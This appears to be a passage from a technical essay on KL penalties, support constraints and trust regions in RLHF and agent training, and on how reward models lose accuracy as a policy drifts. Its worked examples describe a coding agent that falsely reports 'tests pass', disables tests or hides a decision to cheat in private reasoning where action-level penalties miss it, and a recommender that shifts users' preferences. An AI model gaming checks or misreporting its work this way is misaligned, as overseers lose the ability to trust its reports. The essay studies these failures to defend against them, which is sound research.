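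Their full theorem adds error terms for testing on finitely many samples and for clipping. Developers estimate the KL penalty from the log ratios of sampled replies, and often clip extreme values because a few of them can destabilise training. Tang and colleagues show that clipping reduces noise but adds a bias that no amount of data removes. With 10,000 prompts, four replies each and 95% confidence, their rule for balancing noise against bias clips the largest 4.4% of log ratios. But the rule concerns how accurately one can evaluate a given policy, not how a clipped penalty affects training. With a threshold of 5 nats, a reply that has become a million times as likely adds 5 nats to the penalty instead of 13.8, even though such replies raise the coverage coefficient most.

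### Training data or base policy?

The bound depends on divergence from the human model's training data, while the usual penalty measures divergence from the base policy. The two match only if people rated the base policy's own outputs on the tasks the agent now faces. Tang and colleagues point out that the rated outputs usually come from an earlier policy or a mixture of several.

Suppose some reports contain a checklist and others don't. The table gives two ways the base policy can be the wrong reference.

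| Situation | Base policy | Training data | Trained agent | Chi-squared from base policy | Chi-squared from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older model in the training data often wrote checklists | 1% | 20% | 50% | 24.3 | 0.56 |
| The base policy is newer than the ratings | 20% | 1% | 20% | 0 | 3.6 |

With the older model, a penalty towards the base policy would strongly discourage checklists, even though the human model was trained on many of them. When the base policy is newer than the ratings, an agent that has not moved from the base policy incurs no penalty, yet the human model's average error may already be 2.2 times its training error.

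The tasks can differ too. Tang and colleagues prove that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy, taken at the worst prompt. If database repairs make up 10% of the rated tasks but half of the tasks in reinforcement learning, the prompt factor is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{0.1}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.9}} \approx 1.67.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit on the average error is then 0.17 before the agent changes, and 0.47 once it changes as much as in the deleted-tests example on every kind of task. No action penalty can respond to the prompt factor, because the learned policy and the base policy receive the same prompts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), concludes that many reward models, especially those that output only a number, still become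 less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence for using the training data as the reference in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a network to predict the next token in the reward model's training data, and called a reply unsupported if it contained any token to which this network gave zero probability. They then paired replies from reinforcement learning with the initial model's replies to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with a larger "gold" model on 75.9% of the pairs with supported replies, about as often as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of those with unsupported replies, where chance would give 50%. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference, because unsupported replies became more common later in training, when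 the policy had also had longer to find the reward model's mistakes.

Ratings can also go out of date. If a software library has changed since people rated the reports, the human model may give full marks to a report recommending a function that no longer exists. That report can look exactly like the old ones, so penalising the distance between inputs will not help.

### When "tests pass" stops being true

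An agent can bring about the same kind of change itself. Suppose that 70% of the base coding agent's reports say "tests pass", and that the claim is true in 95% of those reports. After training, 70% of the reports still say "tests pass" and the reports are otherwise the same, but the claim is now true in only half of those that make it. A tight limit on steps could cause this, for example, by leaving the agent too few steps to run the tests and fix any failures.

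The reports have the same distribution as before, so every divergence between inputs is zero. Let $v$ record whether the tests really pass, and suppose that nothing changes in the other 30% of episodes. The KL divergence of report and truth together is

$$\text{KL}(x,v) = \underbrace{\text{KL}(x)}_{0} + 0.7\left(0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.95}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.05}\right) \approx 0.58 \text{ nats}.$$

The error bound still holds, but only for the human model's error in predicting the rating of a person who reads only the report. That person would be fooled too, so the model still predicts their rating accurately. But the developer cares whether the tests pass. If the true reward is 1 when they pass and 0 when they fail, the error depends on $v$ as well as $x$, and the bound must use the chi-squared divergence of their joint distribution, which is about 3.0.

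Suppose the human model scores each "tests pass" report at 0.95, the rate at which these reports used to be true, and makes no error on the rest. Its root-mean-square training error is 0.18, so the bound on the average error is 0.36. The actual average error rises from zero to $0.7\times(0.95-0.5) = 0.315$. A developer who used the input divergence, which is zero, would have expected an average error of at most 0.18.

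A penalty on the whole trajectory does include this change, because the trajectory contains the files the agent leaves behind, and those files determine whether the tests pass. The summed action KL must therefore be at least 0.58 nats, by the data-processing inequality. An input penalty does not count the loss of honesty or harmless changes such as switching between equivalent commands.

A trajectory penalty includes this change but does not necessarily prevent it. The switch of commands added 17.6 nats, thirty times as much. A trajectory penalty also does not necessarily favour honest improvement. If training raises the share of reports with the claim from 70% to 90%, an input penalty adds 0.12 nats whether the agent repairs more programs or lies about them. If the KL also distinguishes true claims from false ones, it stays at 0.12 nats when 95% of the claims remain true and rises to 0.34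 when all the additional claims are false. But these are only lower limits on the action KL. Repairing more programs may require the agent to change its actions at many steps, while lying requires it to change one sentence, so the total penalty could easily be higher for the honest agent.

### Matching the training data or staying within it

Even where only the input matters, a developer has to decide what counts as close to the training distribution. "Close" could mean that the agent produces each kind of input about as often as it occurs in the training data, or that the agent produces only kinds that occur there, in any proportion.

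Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, have compared these options. The agent learns to estimate the future reward of each action, but its estimates are reliable only for actions like those in the recordings. If it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose reward is overestimated. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argue that matching the recorded distribution is stricter than necessary. If the recordings come from a policy that chooses almost at random, an agent that has to match them must also act almost at random, even if the data show which actions are good. With ten equally likely actions, always taking the best one adds $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats per step to a KL penalty, or 230 nats over a hundred steps. A *support constraint*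 forbids only actions whose probability in the data is below a threshold, so it would allow this policy without penalty.

In experiments with simulated robots, Kumar and colleagues approximated a support constraint with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, computed from only a few sampled actions at a time. With so few samples, the statistic depends mainly on which actions occur and much less on how often. On a million recorded steps from a half-trained policy, their method did better than an earlier one that stays close to the recorded distribution. Their method did worse on these data when they replaced the statistic with a KL constraint, even after tuning the constraint by hand. The KL constraint worked well in some other cases, such as recordings of a near-optimal policy, where there is little reason to depart from the data.

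The support constraint is looser but requires a stronger assumption. Kumar and colleagues assume that the estimates are fairly accurate everywhere within the data, whereas the chi-squared bound needs accuracy only on average. Suppose a human model is wrong by one point on 1% of its training inputs and exact on the rest. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1. Under a support constraint, the agent may always produce inputs that the model gets wrong, and the average error is then 1. The chi-squared divergence of that policy is 99, so a chi-squared penalty would strongly discourage it.

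There is also a difficulty with long sequences. The theory of Kumar and colleagues measures how far the allowed policies can move from the data with a coefficient $C$, which satisfies

$$C(\Pi_\epsilon) \;\le\; C(\beta)\left(1+\frac{\gamma\,(1-\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\epsilon)}\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is the policy that produced the data, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the set of policies that use only actions that $\beta$ takes with probability at least $\epsilon$. $f(\epsilon)$ is the smallest share of time that $\beta$ spends in any state these policies can reach. If an agent can take ten actions in a row that each have a probability of 0.1, it can reach a state that $\beta$ reaches about once in ten billion attempts. The bound is then too large to be useful. People may never have rated that combination of actions, even though each action is familiar.

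Dai and colleagues apply a support constraint to reward models. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), adds the next-token predictor to the reward model as a second output, with almost no loss of accuracy in the scores. While the policy trains, the method computes the value of each token $a$ after a text $s$ as

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \beta(a\mid s)>0,\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

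where $\beta$ is now the predictor for the reward model's training data and $Q_{\min}$ is the value of receiving the lowest possible reward forever. Unsupported tokens therefore look as bad as possible. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as without the constraint. Dai and colleagues prove that an exact version of the method keeps improving the policy until it is the best that supported tokens allow.

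The tests of BSPO used a seven-billion-parameter chat model and reward models of three sizes. At all three sizes, the gold score kept rising along with the proxy score. Most of the five alternatives, including a KL penalty and two kinds of reward-model ensemble, over-optimised. BSPO also moved the policy further from the initial model, as measured by KL, before anything went wrong. With the KL penalty, gold reward began to fall at shorter distances, at every coefficient that allowed the policy to move far enough. We would expect this if the reward model stays accurate far from the base policy in some directions but only close to it in others.

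The gold model was itself a reward model, and more consistent than people are. Dai and colleagues also warn that a new kind of prompt may have no supported reply. A more basic limitation for a coding agent is that a false "tests pass" contains only familiar tokens, so penalising unfamiliar ones would not prevent it.

### Distance in the reward model's features

An exact input penalty requires each report's density ratio, which is hard to estimate because many trajectories lead to the same report. One alternative is to use the human model's internal features to measure how unusual the report is.

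In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), Miao, Ding and colleagues extend the reward model from their earlier paper, *InfoRM* (2024). The model compresses each reply into a short list of numbers before computing a score. Training rewards these numbers for predicting which reply people preferred and penalises them for carrying any other information about the reply. This is meant to remove incidental features such as length.

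The researchers then compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the compressed versions $s$ of the initial model's replies. They subtract a multiple of the *Mahalanobis distance* from the reward of each new reply:

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

With one feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also takes correlations into account. Suppose longer reports usually list more checks, with a correlation of 0.9 between length and number of checks. A report that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 1.5. A report that is 1.5 standard deviations below average in length but 1.5 above average in checks has a distance of 6.7, because short reports rarely list so many checks.

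Miao and colleagues trained four chat models and had GPT-4 compare the replies, using the same reward model throughout. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the models with the distance penalty won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Model | Helpfulness, against KL penalty | Harmlessness, against KL penalty | Helpfulness, against no penalty | Harmlessness, against no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
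| Llama2-7B | 57–13 | 30–24 | 28–24 | 39–16 |
| Llama3-8B | 62–17 | 32–26 | 26–21 | 44–18 |
| Mistral-7B | 51–16 | 33–27 | 32–19 | 42–20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–17 | 32–28 | 32–28 | 35–20 |

The distance penalty won every comparison, but it beat KL by a wide margin only on helpfulness. There the compressed reward model showed no visible hacking even without a penalty, so the KL penalty mostly prevented useful changes. A smaller KL coefficient might have narrowed the gap. On harmlessness, where some hacking remained, the distance penalty was clearly better than no penalty but only slightly better than KL. The results therefore support the claim that an input penalty leaves more room for improvement, more than the claim that it prevents more hacking.

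The distance can also be used to detect hacking during training. If the compressed replies are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a known distribution, and about 1% of ordinary replies should exceed its 99th percentile. Miao and colleagues treat replies above that threshold as outliers and track their share. In training with a standard reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The replies that GPT-4 labelled as hacked, for faults such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, were consistently among the outliers. However, outliers in the features of a standard reward model did not reliably indicate hacking, so the method depends on the compression.

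The reference here is the initial model's replies, although the reward model was trained on separate preference data. Computing $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from that data instead would be simple and would fit the error bound better. A single mean and covariance can also be misleading. If the rated reports form two separate clusters, the mean lies between them, and a report unlike any that people rated could have a distance of almost zero.

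The penalty works more like a support constraint than like the constraint on distributions its paper describes. An agent that wrote the same typical report every time would incur almost no penalty, even though its reports would have almost none of the variety in the data. The distance also depends only on the report, so it is the same whether a report of "tests pass" is true or false.

### Retraining the human model as the agent changes

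Instead of keeping the agent near the old data, a developer can try to make the human model accurate where the agent now is. New ratings are the most reliable way. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper one that reuses the old ratings but gives more weight to those that resemble the current policy's outputs. If people preferred reply $y_w$ to $y_l$ for prompt $x$, the weight of that comparison is

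$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Minimising the weighted loss gives the reward model that fits best on the current policy's replies if data is unlimited, but with limited data a few heavily weighted comparisons can dominate the loss. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of examples by dividing the actual number by the average squared weight. If the chi-squared divergence for one reply is 6.9, the average squared weight for a pair is $(1 + 6.9)^2$, or about 62, so 60,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of less than a thousand.

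Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times as likely counts for only about 1.4% more. They retrain the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also move the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy, reasoning that the new reward model should be accurate there.

On the Reddit summarisation task, a gold reward model rated a one-billion-parameter model's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family, the rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about three percentage points.

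It is less clear that the weights cause the improvement. In a separate test with one random seed, ordinary training scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and only moving the KL reference gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. A weaker KL penalty towards the original policy did not do as well, so the benefit does not come only from letting the policy change more. But because the weights are so flat, some of the remaining four points may come from retraining the reward model rather than from the weighting. Moving the reference also removes the limit on total change, so the agent's safety then depends on the retrained model being accurate on the new distribution.

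In principle, reweighting could also deal with the "tests pass" problem if the developer computes the weights from whole trajectories. Weights computed from the reports alone would all equal 1, because the reports have not changed. Among trajectories that end with the claim, however, false claims have become ten times as common and true ones about half as common. If the original raters had checked the tests, their reweighted ratings would reflect that the claim is now true only half the time, and retraining the human model on them would lower its score from 0.95 to 0.5. The developer would need complete logs of the rated episodes and the probability of each episode under the policy that produced it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that needing these probabilities is a limitation when preference data come from other policies.

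### Which variables should the penalty cover?

A penalty can cover more than the report without covering the whole trajectory. For the coding agent, a developer might include the report, the result of a fresh test run and a check that the test files are unchanged. This penalty would include the 0.58 nats for the false claims and add nothing for the switch between equivalent commands. But if the developer can observe the test result and the state of the test files in every episode, it may be simpler to add them to the human model's input and collect ratings that take them into account. The human model could then give a false claim a lower score, whereas a penalty discourages false claims only to the extent that they become more common.

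A penalty is more useful for variables that matter but nobody knows how to score. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, study one of these, the preferences of a recommender system's users. A recommender that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The engagement score doesn't reveal the problem, because users do engage more.

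Carroll and colleagues choose reference preferences that they consider fairly safe, rather than trying to define which shifts are bad. They then check whether the recommended items would also have suited a user with those preferences. The references are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised objective adds up the engagement value of the same items under current, initial and random-recommender preferences.

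In simulation, they trained recommenders with and without the two additional terms.

| Value of the chosen items under | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without the penalty drove almost all users to the same preferences, and the items it showed them had no value by their original standards. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced measured engagement by about 30%. The researchers had designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, so these figures show that the penalty can work but don't measure how much real recommenders manipulate people.

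The choice of reference matters as much here as for reports. Measuring value by a user's initial preferences is similar to freezing a human model before training, and it counts learning to enjoy something new as harm. Carroll and colleagues included the random recommender partly because people's preferences change anyway. They accept that the penalty will rule out some harmless recommenders, because any list of safe changes will be incomplete.

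Preferences are also hidden, so the developer has to infer them from what users click. Carroll and colleagues trained a predictive model on 7,500 interactions, each ten steps long, and used it both to simulate users during training and to estimate the three values. For the recommender trained with the penalty, the model estimated a total of 15.2, close to the correct 15.5. For the one trained without it, the model estimated 7.2, but the correct total was 3.4. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but they were far less accurate for the recommender that had moved users further from their usual preferences. A penalty on a hidden variable therefore relies on a second human model, which also needs inputs close to its own training data.

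## What do these penalties control when language models are trained on long tasks?

Developers who train language-model agents still mostly measure changes in actions, but in 2025 and 2026 the policy they measure from changed. Many recipes no longer use a base policy and limit only the distance from the *sampling policy*, the version of the model that generated the latest batch of attempts, and training keeps replacing that version.

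### Who still penalises distance from a base policy?

Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, describes how the use of these penalties has changed. Training on a learned reward model traditionally included a KL penalty towards the starting model. Developers who trained reasoning models on automatically checked answers often dropped it. Developers training agents that use tools have brought limits back, though mostly on distance from the sampling policy. The older penalty is still used in some places. For example, the public training library open-instruct gives it a fixed coefficient of 0.05.

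Several recipes for long tasks have no such penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model for coding and agent work, removes the KL term from its reasoning stage to speed up improvement. According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) also set the KL coefficient to zero when they trained open models to work in a computer terminal with up to 64 tool calls per task. Lambert, who worked on *TMAX*, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

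Dropping the penalty is easier to defend when a program, rather than a human model, checks the result. But a program can also reward bad work. Ivison and colleagues used an AI judge, which found that 76% of their original tasks had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. After they repaired or discarded the faulty tasks, the nine-billion-parameter model they trained scored 65.6% on a set of terminal tasks, up from 59.8%.

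That defence doesn't extend to the stage of *GLM-5* that trains on learned reward models. The report acknowledges that models that output only a score are prone to reward hacking, and it mixes them with fixed rules and language-model judges. It also adds answers by human experts to keep the style natural. A final stage then pulls the model towards checkpoints from earlier stages by rewarding each token with

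$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

This stage works like a KL penalty towards a fixed model, except that the fixed model has itself been through reinforcement learning. It recovers lost skills, but if the earlier stage had already moved the model away from the outputs that people rated, this stage would preserve that shift.

A model trained without a penalty may not move far from its starting point. Lambert shows a training run of about a million episodes with a penalty coefficient of zero, in which the KL from the starting model rose and then wandered. He also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the original policy. This tendency does not guarantee that a model will stay close, and their evidence concerns how much a model forgets, not how accurately a reward model scores it.

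### Why a limit on each update does not limit the total

Training usually takes several updates from one batch of samples. The policy changes with each update, so training corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the sampling policy. The correction becomes less reliable as the two policies move further apart. They can differ even before the first update, because developers use separate software for sampling and training, and rounding differences change the probabilities slightly. Lambert reports that in the terminal project, there was no instability below five turns, but it increased past ten.

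The standard remedy, from PPO, ignores updates that would push a token's probability ratio further outside a fixed range. *GLM-5* uses a range of 0.8 to 1.28 in its reasoning stage. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that ratios are a poor guide for rare tokens, because a tiny change in probability can produce a huge ratio. Once an estimate of the total variation exceeds a threshold, their method, DPPO, ignores updates that would move a token's probability further from what it was when the token was sampled. Ivison and colleagues use DPPO with a threshold of 0.1.

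| Change in one token's probability | Ratio | Change in probability | PPO range 0.8–1.28 | DPPO threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 | Allows | Stops |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 100 | 0.099 | Stops | Allows |

DPPO's choice makes sense for keeping updates stable, since a rare token hardly affects the estimate. But keeping a human model's inputs on its training distribution requires limiting changes to rare tokens too. The token in the second row could be the one a coding agent uses to disable a test, and making it a hundred times more likely would give the human model inputs that barely appeared in its training data.

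Neither rule limits the total change, because each new batch comes from the updated policy and the measured distance starts again near zero. For example, the base policy made the false claim of a senior engineer's approval in one report in 22,000. If the claim depended on a single token and every round raised its probability by a factor of 1.28, it would appear in half of all reports after 38 rounds. Ivison and colleagues train for 500 steps. A KL penalty towards the base policy would measure this change as 4.3 nats, whether training took 38 rounds or 3,800.

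*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that DPPO gives no corrective signal once a token is outside the limit. It proposes a replacement that weakens updates that move the policy away from the latest sampling policy and strengthens those that bring it back. This also leaves the total change over training unlimited, because the sampling policy itself changes as training proceeds.

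### Which tokens count, and how trainers add them up

A transcript of tool use alternates between the agent's tokens and text from its environment, such as file contents and error messages. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, keep tool outputs in the history that the agent reads but do not treat them as its actions. This convention is right for a KL penalty because the tools' probabilities cancel, so the penalty summed over the agent's own tokens, including those that end a turn, equals the KL divergence over full transcripts.

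If a developer forgets to mask a tool output $o$ after a history $h$, the code adds the log ratio of the two models' predictions of it. On average that comes to

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(o\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(o\mid h)}\Big] = \text{KL}\big(p\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)-\text{KL}\big(p\,\big\|\,\pi\big),$$

where $p$ is the tool's actual distribution. This is how much better the trained model predicts the tool than the base model does. If it predicts each token of a 2,000-token log better by 0.01 nats, the log adds 20 nats, although the agent did nothing unusual. The penalty would discourage the agent from using tools it has learned to understand. It would even pay the agent for calling tools whose output it now predicts worse.

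Leaving out the agent's private reasoning causes the opposite error. If the trained agent decides in its reasoning to cheat, and then acts as the base model would after the same decision, all the divergence is in the reasoning tokens, so a penalty computed only on commands and replies is zero.

Subtracting the average KL per token from the reward lets an agent dilute the penalty by adding steps. *GLM-5* divides the whole loss by the transcript's length. In a recipe whose loss includes a KL term, this would shrink the reward and KL terms by the same factor, so the trade-off between reward and summed KL within a transcript would stay the same, but long transcripts would have less influence on the update.

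There is a less visible problem in how trainers estimate the KL. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two formulas for a sampled token, with $\rho = \pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$:

$$K_1 = -\ln\rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho-1-\ln\rho.$$

Both formulas have the correct average, but training follows the gradient, which can still be wrong. The gradient depends on whether the trainer subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it directly to the loss.

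| Estimate and place | Average gradient | What Shah and colleagues observed |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | Correct for the summed KL | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | Zero | Instability |
| $K_3$ in the reward | Biased | Collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | Biased | Stable |

A developer who puts $K_1$ in the loss therefore has a penalty whose gradient averages zero. The last row is the version used in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. Its gradient, worked out from the formula in Shah and colleagues, pulls the action probabilities in each state towards the base policy (with the base policy first in the KL). But it treats the states as given, so it omits the effect of early actions on later states. Suppose both policies open an unfamiliar tool equally often, and afterwards the trained agent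 departs from the base policy by 5 nats. The correct gradient discourages both opening the tool and the later departures, while GRPO's version discourages only the later departures.

When Shah and colleagues trained models on mathematics with samples from the current policy, the unbiased version gave better results on mathematics and on other kinds of task. They also found that a KL penalty can stabilise training on out-of-date samples, so it is still useful even when the reward is a reliable check.

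### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues showed that the classical bound is useless for long responses, and they also derive tighter ones. These bounds apply when a trainer estimates the improvement in reward by correcting each token's probability but leaving the histories as the sampling policy produced them. The error is the actual improvement minus the estimated improvement. At each position, it is at most $4\epsilon$ times the total variation between the histories of the sampling policy and the policy being trained, where $\epsilon$ is the largest total variation between the two policies at any token.

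The classical bound allows the histories to drift apart by up to $\epsilon$ per token, so its sum over positions grows with the square of the length. A limit on KL implies slower drift, because KL adds along a sequence and Pinsker's inequality takes a square root of the sum. The table gives the bounds for $T = 4{,}096$ tokens, with a largest per-token KL of $\delta = 0.0001$ and a summed KL of $D = 0.01$.

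| Bound | Limit on the shift in histories at token $t$ | Limit on the error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | $(t-1)\,\epsilon$ | $T(T-1)\,\delta$ | 1,677 |
| Pinsker-marginal | $\sqrt{(t-1)\,\delta/2}$ | $\tfrac43\,T^{3/2}\,\delta$ | 35.0 |
| Mixed | $\sqrt{D/2}$ | $2T\sqrt{\delta D}$ | 8.2 |

Measuring total variation separately can lower the last figure to 4.1, but the reward lies between 0 and 1, so this is still too large to rule anything out. Both KL figures would have to be about eight times smaller for the mixed bound to fall to 1.

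All these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token. Li and colleagues argue that ignoring individual tokens doesn't help, because the two policies still differ there and the rest of the sequence still depends on it. Their method, Trust Region Masking, discards the entire sequence $y$ unless it stays within the limit throughout:

$$M(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{sample}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\le\delta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

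The trainer can compute this exactly if it stores the sampling policy's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. It still divides by the original number, so rejected sequences contribute nothing to the update.

The guarantee holds only if the limit is met in every history the policies can reach. Li and colleagues treat an acceptance rate above 70% as evidence that it is, but strictly, a single rejected sequence proves that it isn't. In their test on competition mathematics, a limit of 0.05 kept training stable where PPO's clipping did not, and so did a limit of 0.001 on the average KL per token. Limits twice as loose failed when used alone but worked when combined. These results are useful, but the theory does not explain them, because the mixed bound is 183 with $\delta = 0.05$ and the same summed KL. In their conference abstract, they make the milder claim that the method "reduces the vacuity"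 of the old bounds.

### Token ratios stay steady while states drift

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the drift during GRPO training. The ratio for individual tokens stayed fairly stable throughout a response, but the ratio for states (everything written so far) moved steadily away from 1 at later positions.

A state's ratio is the product of the token ratios before it. Including the current token, the exact correction at position $t$ is

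$$\mathcal R_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

GRPO uses only the last factor. The full product is correct but extremely noisy. If the log ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 0.02, the variance of the product after 10,000 tokens is $e^{4}-1$, or about 54, and it grows exponentially with length. Training with the full product was highly unstable. Cai and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean, $\mathcal R_t^{1/t}$, whose variance in the same example is about $4\times10^{-8}$.

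This steadies training at the price of no longer measuring the full shift. If every token becomes 0.1% more likely, a text of 10,000 tokens becomes about 22,000 times as likely, but the geometric mean is only 1.001. Cai and colleagues partly compensate by narrowing the permitted range as the text gets longer, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Their settings still allow large shifts. Taking 20,000 tokens, the maximum response length, as the end of their schedule gives these limits:

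| Position | Highest geometric mean before clipping | Corresponding ratio for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0191 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.0053 | 205 |
| 10,000 | 1.0010 | 19,600 |
| 20,000 | 1.0004 | 3,000 |

Qwen3-8B-Base trained with the method, TAPO, averaged 41.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 27.7% with GRPO, a relative gain of 48%. On four coding benchmarks it averaged 58.6% against 52.4%, a gain of 12%. But GRPO was a weak baseline, and most of the gain over it does not require a correction for states. RIPO, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that corrects only individual tokens, reached 40.5% on mathematics and 57.2% on coding. Cai and colleagues removed the KL penalty from every method they compared, so none of the methods limited the distance from the starting model.

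### Treating a whole turn as one action

An agent's environment responds only after a complete turn, such as a command or a search query. Ren and colleagues therefore count turns rather than tokens. For a task of $N$ turns, they prove that the new policy's improvement is at least

$$\mathcal S - 2A\,N(N-1)\,\alpha^2,$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the improvement predicted on the old policy's histories, $A$ is the largest advantage of any turn, and $\alpha$ is the largest total variation between the two policies' distributions over a complete turn. The penalty still grows quadratically, but in the number of turns.

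Correcting token by token adds a further penalty, because the earlier tokens in each turn also shift. Suppose a task has 10 turns of at most 500 tokens, the reward lies between 0 and 1, and the KL of each token is at most 0.000002. By the chain rule, the KL of a complete turn is at most 0.001. The turn-level penalty is 0.09, so a predicted gain above 0.09 guarantees improvement. Token-level correction adds another 4.99 to the penalty, which exceeds the largest possible gain in reward, 1.

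Ren and colleagues' method, MPO, weights each token by the probability ratio of its whole turn. It also estimates separately how much each turn, and each token within the turn, contributed to the result. With a four-billion-parameter model, MPO correctly answered 48.1% of questions on a web-search benchmark at the first attempt, compared with 45.7% when they replaced the turn ratios with token ratios and 43.8% for the best competing method. This replacement lowered every score they report, at both model sizes. They trained each method only once per size, so the smaller differences may be noise.

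### What this means for a human model's inputs

Trust Region Masking, TAPO and MPO all aim to stabilise training, and the papers judge them by scores on mathematics, code or agent tasks. The papers do not test whether a learned human model stays accurate. If that model is flawed, more stable training could even make the results worse, because a run that no longer collapses after 300 steps can go on exploiting the model's error for 1,000.

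The drift that Cai and colleagues measured still matters for a human model that reads the whole transcript, because the state ratio at the last token is the density ratio of that model's input. Their version compares the input with the latest samples, but a developer could instead put the base policy's probabilities in the denominator, which requires running the frozen base model once over each transcript. Transcripts with unusually high ratios would then be good candidates for fresh human ratings. If the human model reads only the final report, the transcript's ratio can be high for harmless reasons, such as a switch between equivalent commands.

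*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which studies preferences in conversations, comes closer to the problem. It considers chatbots trained to improve one reply at a time in recorded conversations whose earlier turns came from another policy. Once the chatbot is in use, its own earlier replies make up the history, so low error on the recordings no longer guarantees good replies. The paper's method, REFUEL, has the current model hold whole conversations with a simulated user and trains it to predict how much better one continuation will turn out than another. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in long conversations.

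This is the same remedy as DAgger's, with the same limit. The chatbot now trains on the histories it creates, but the human model's training data will not include ratings of those histories unless someone collects them.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns from preferences between two complete conversations, so a human model fitted to those preferences would take the whole conversation as its input. In a simulated lesson between a teacher and a student, the method did better than training on preferences about single replies. If the user responds to a given history in the same way whichever policy produced it, the summed KL over the chatbot's own tokens would exactly equal the KL of that human model's inputs. This equality no longer holds when raters judge one reply at a time, because a penalty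 on the reply alone leaves out the shift in the conversation before it.
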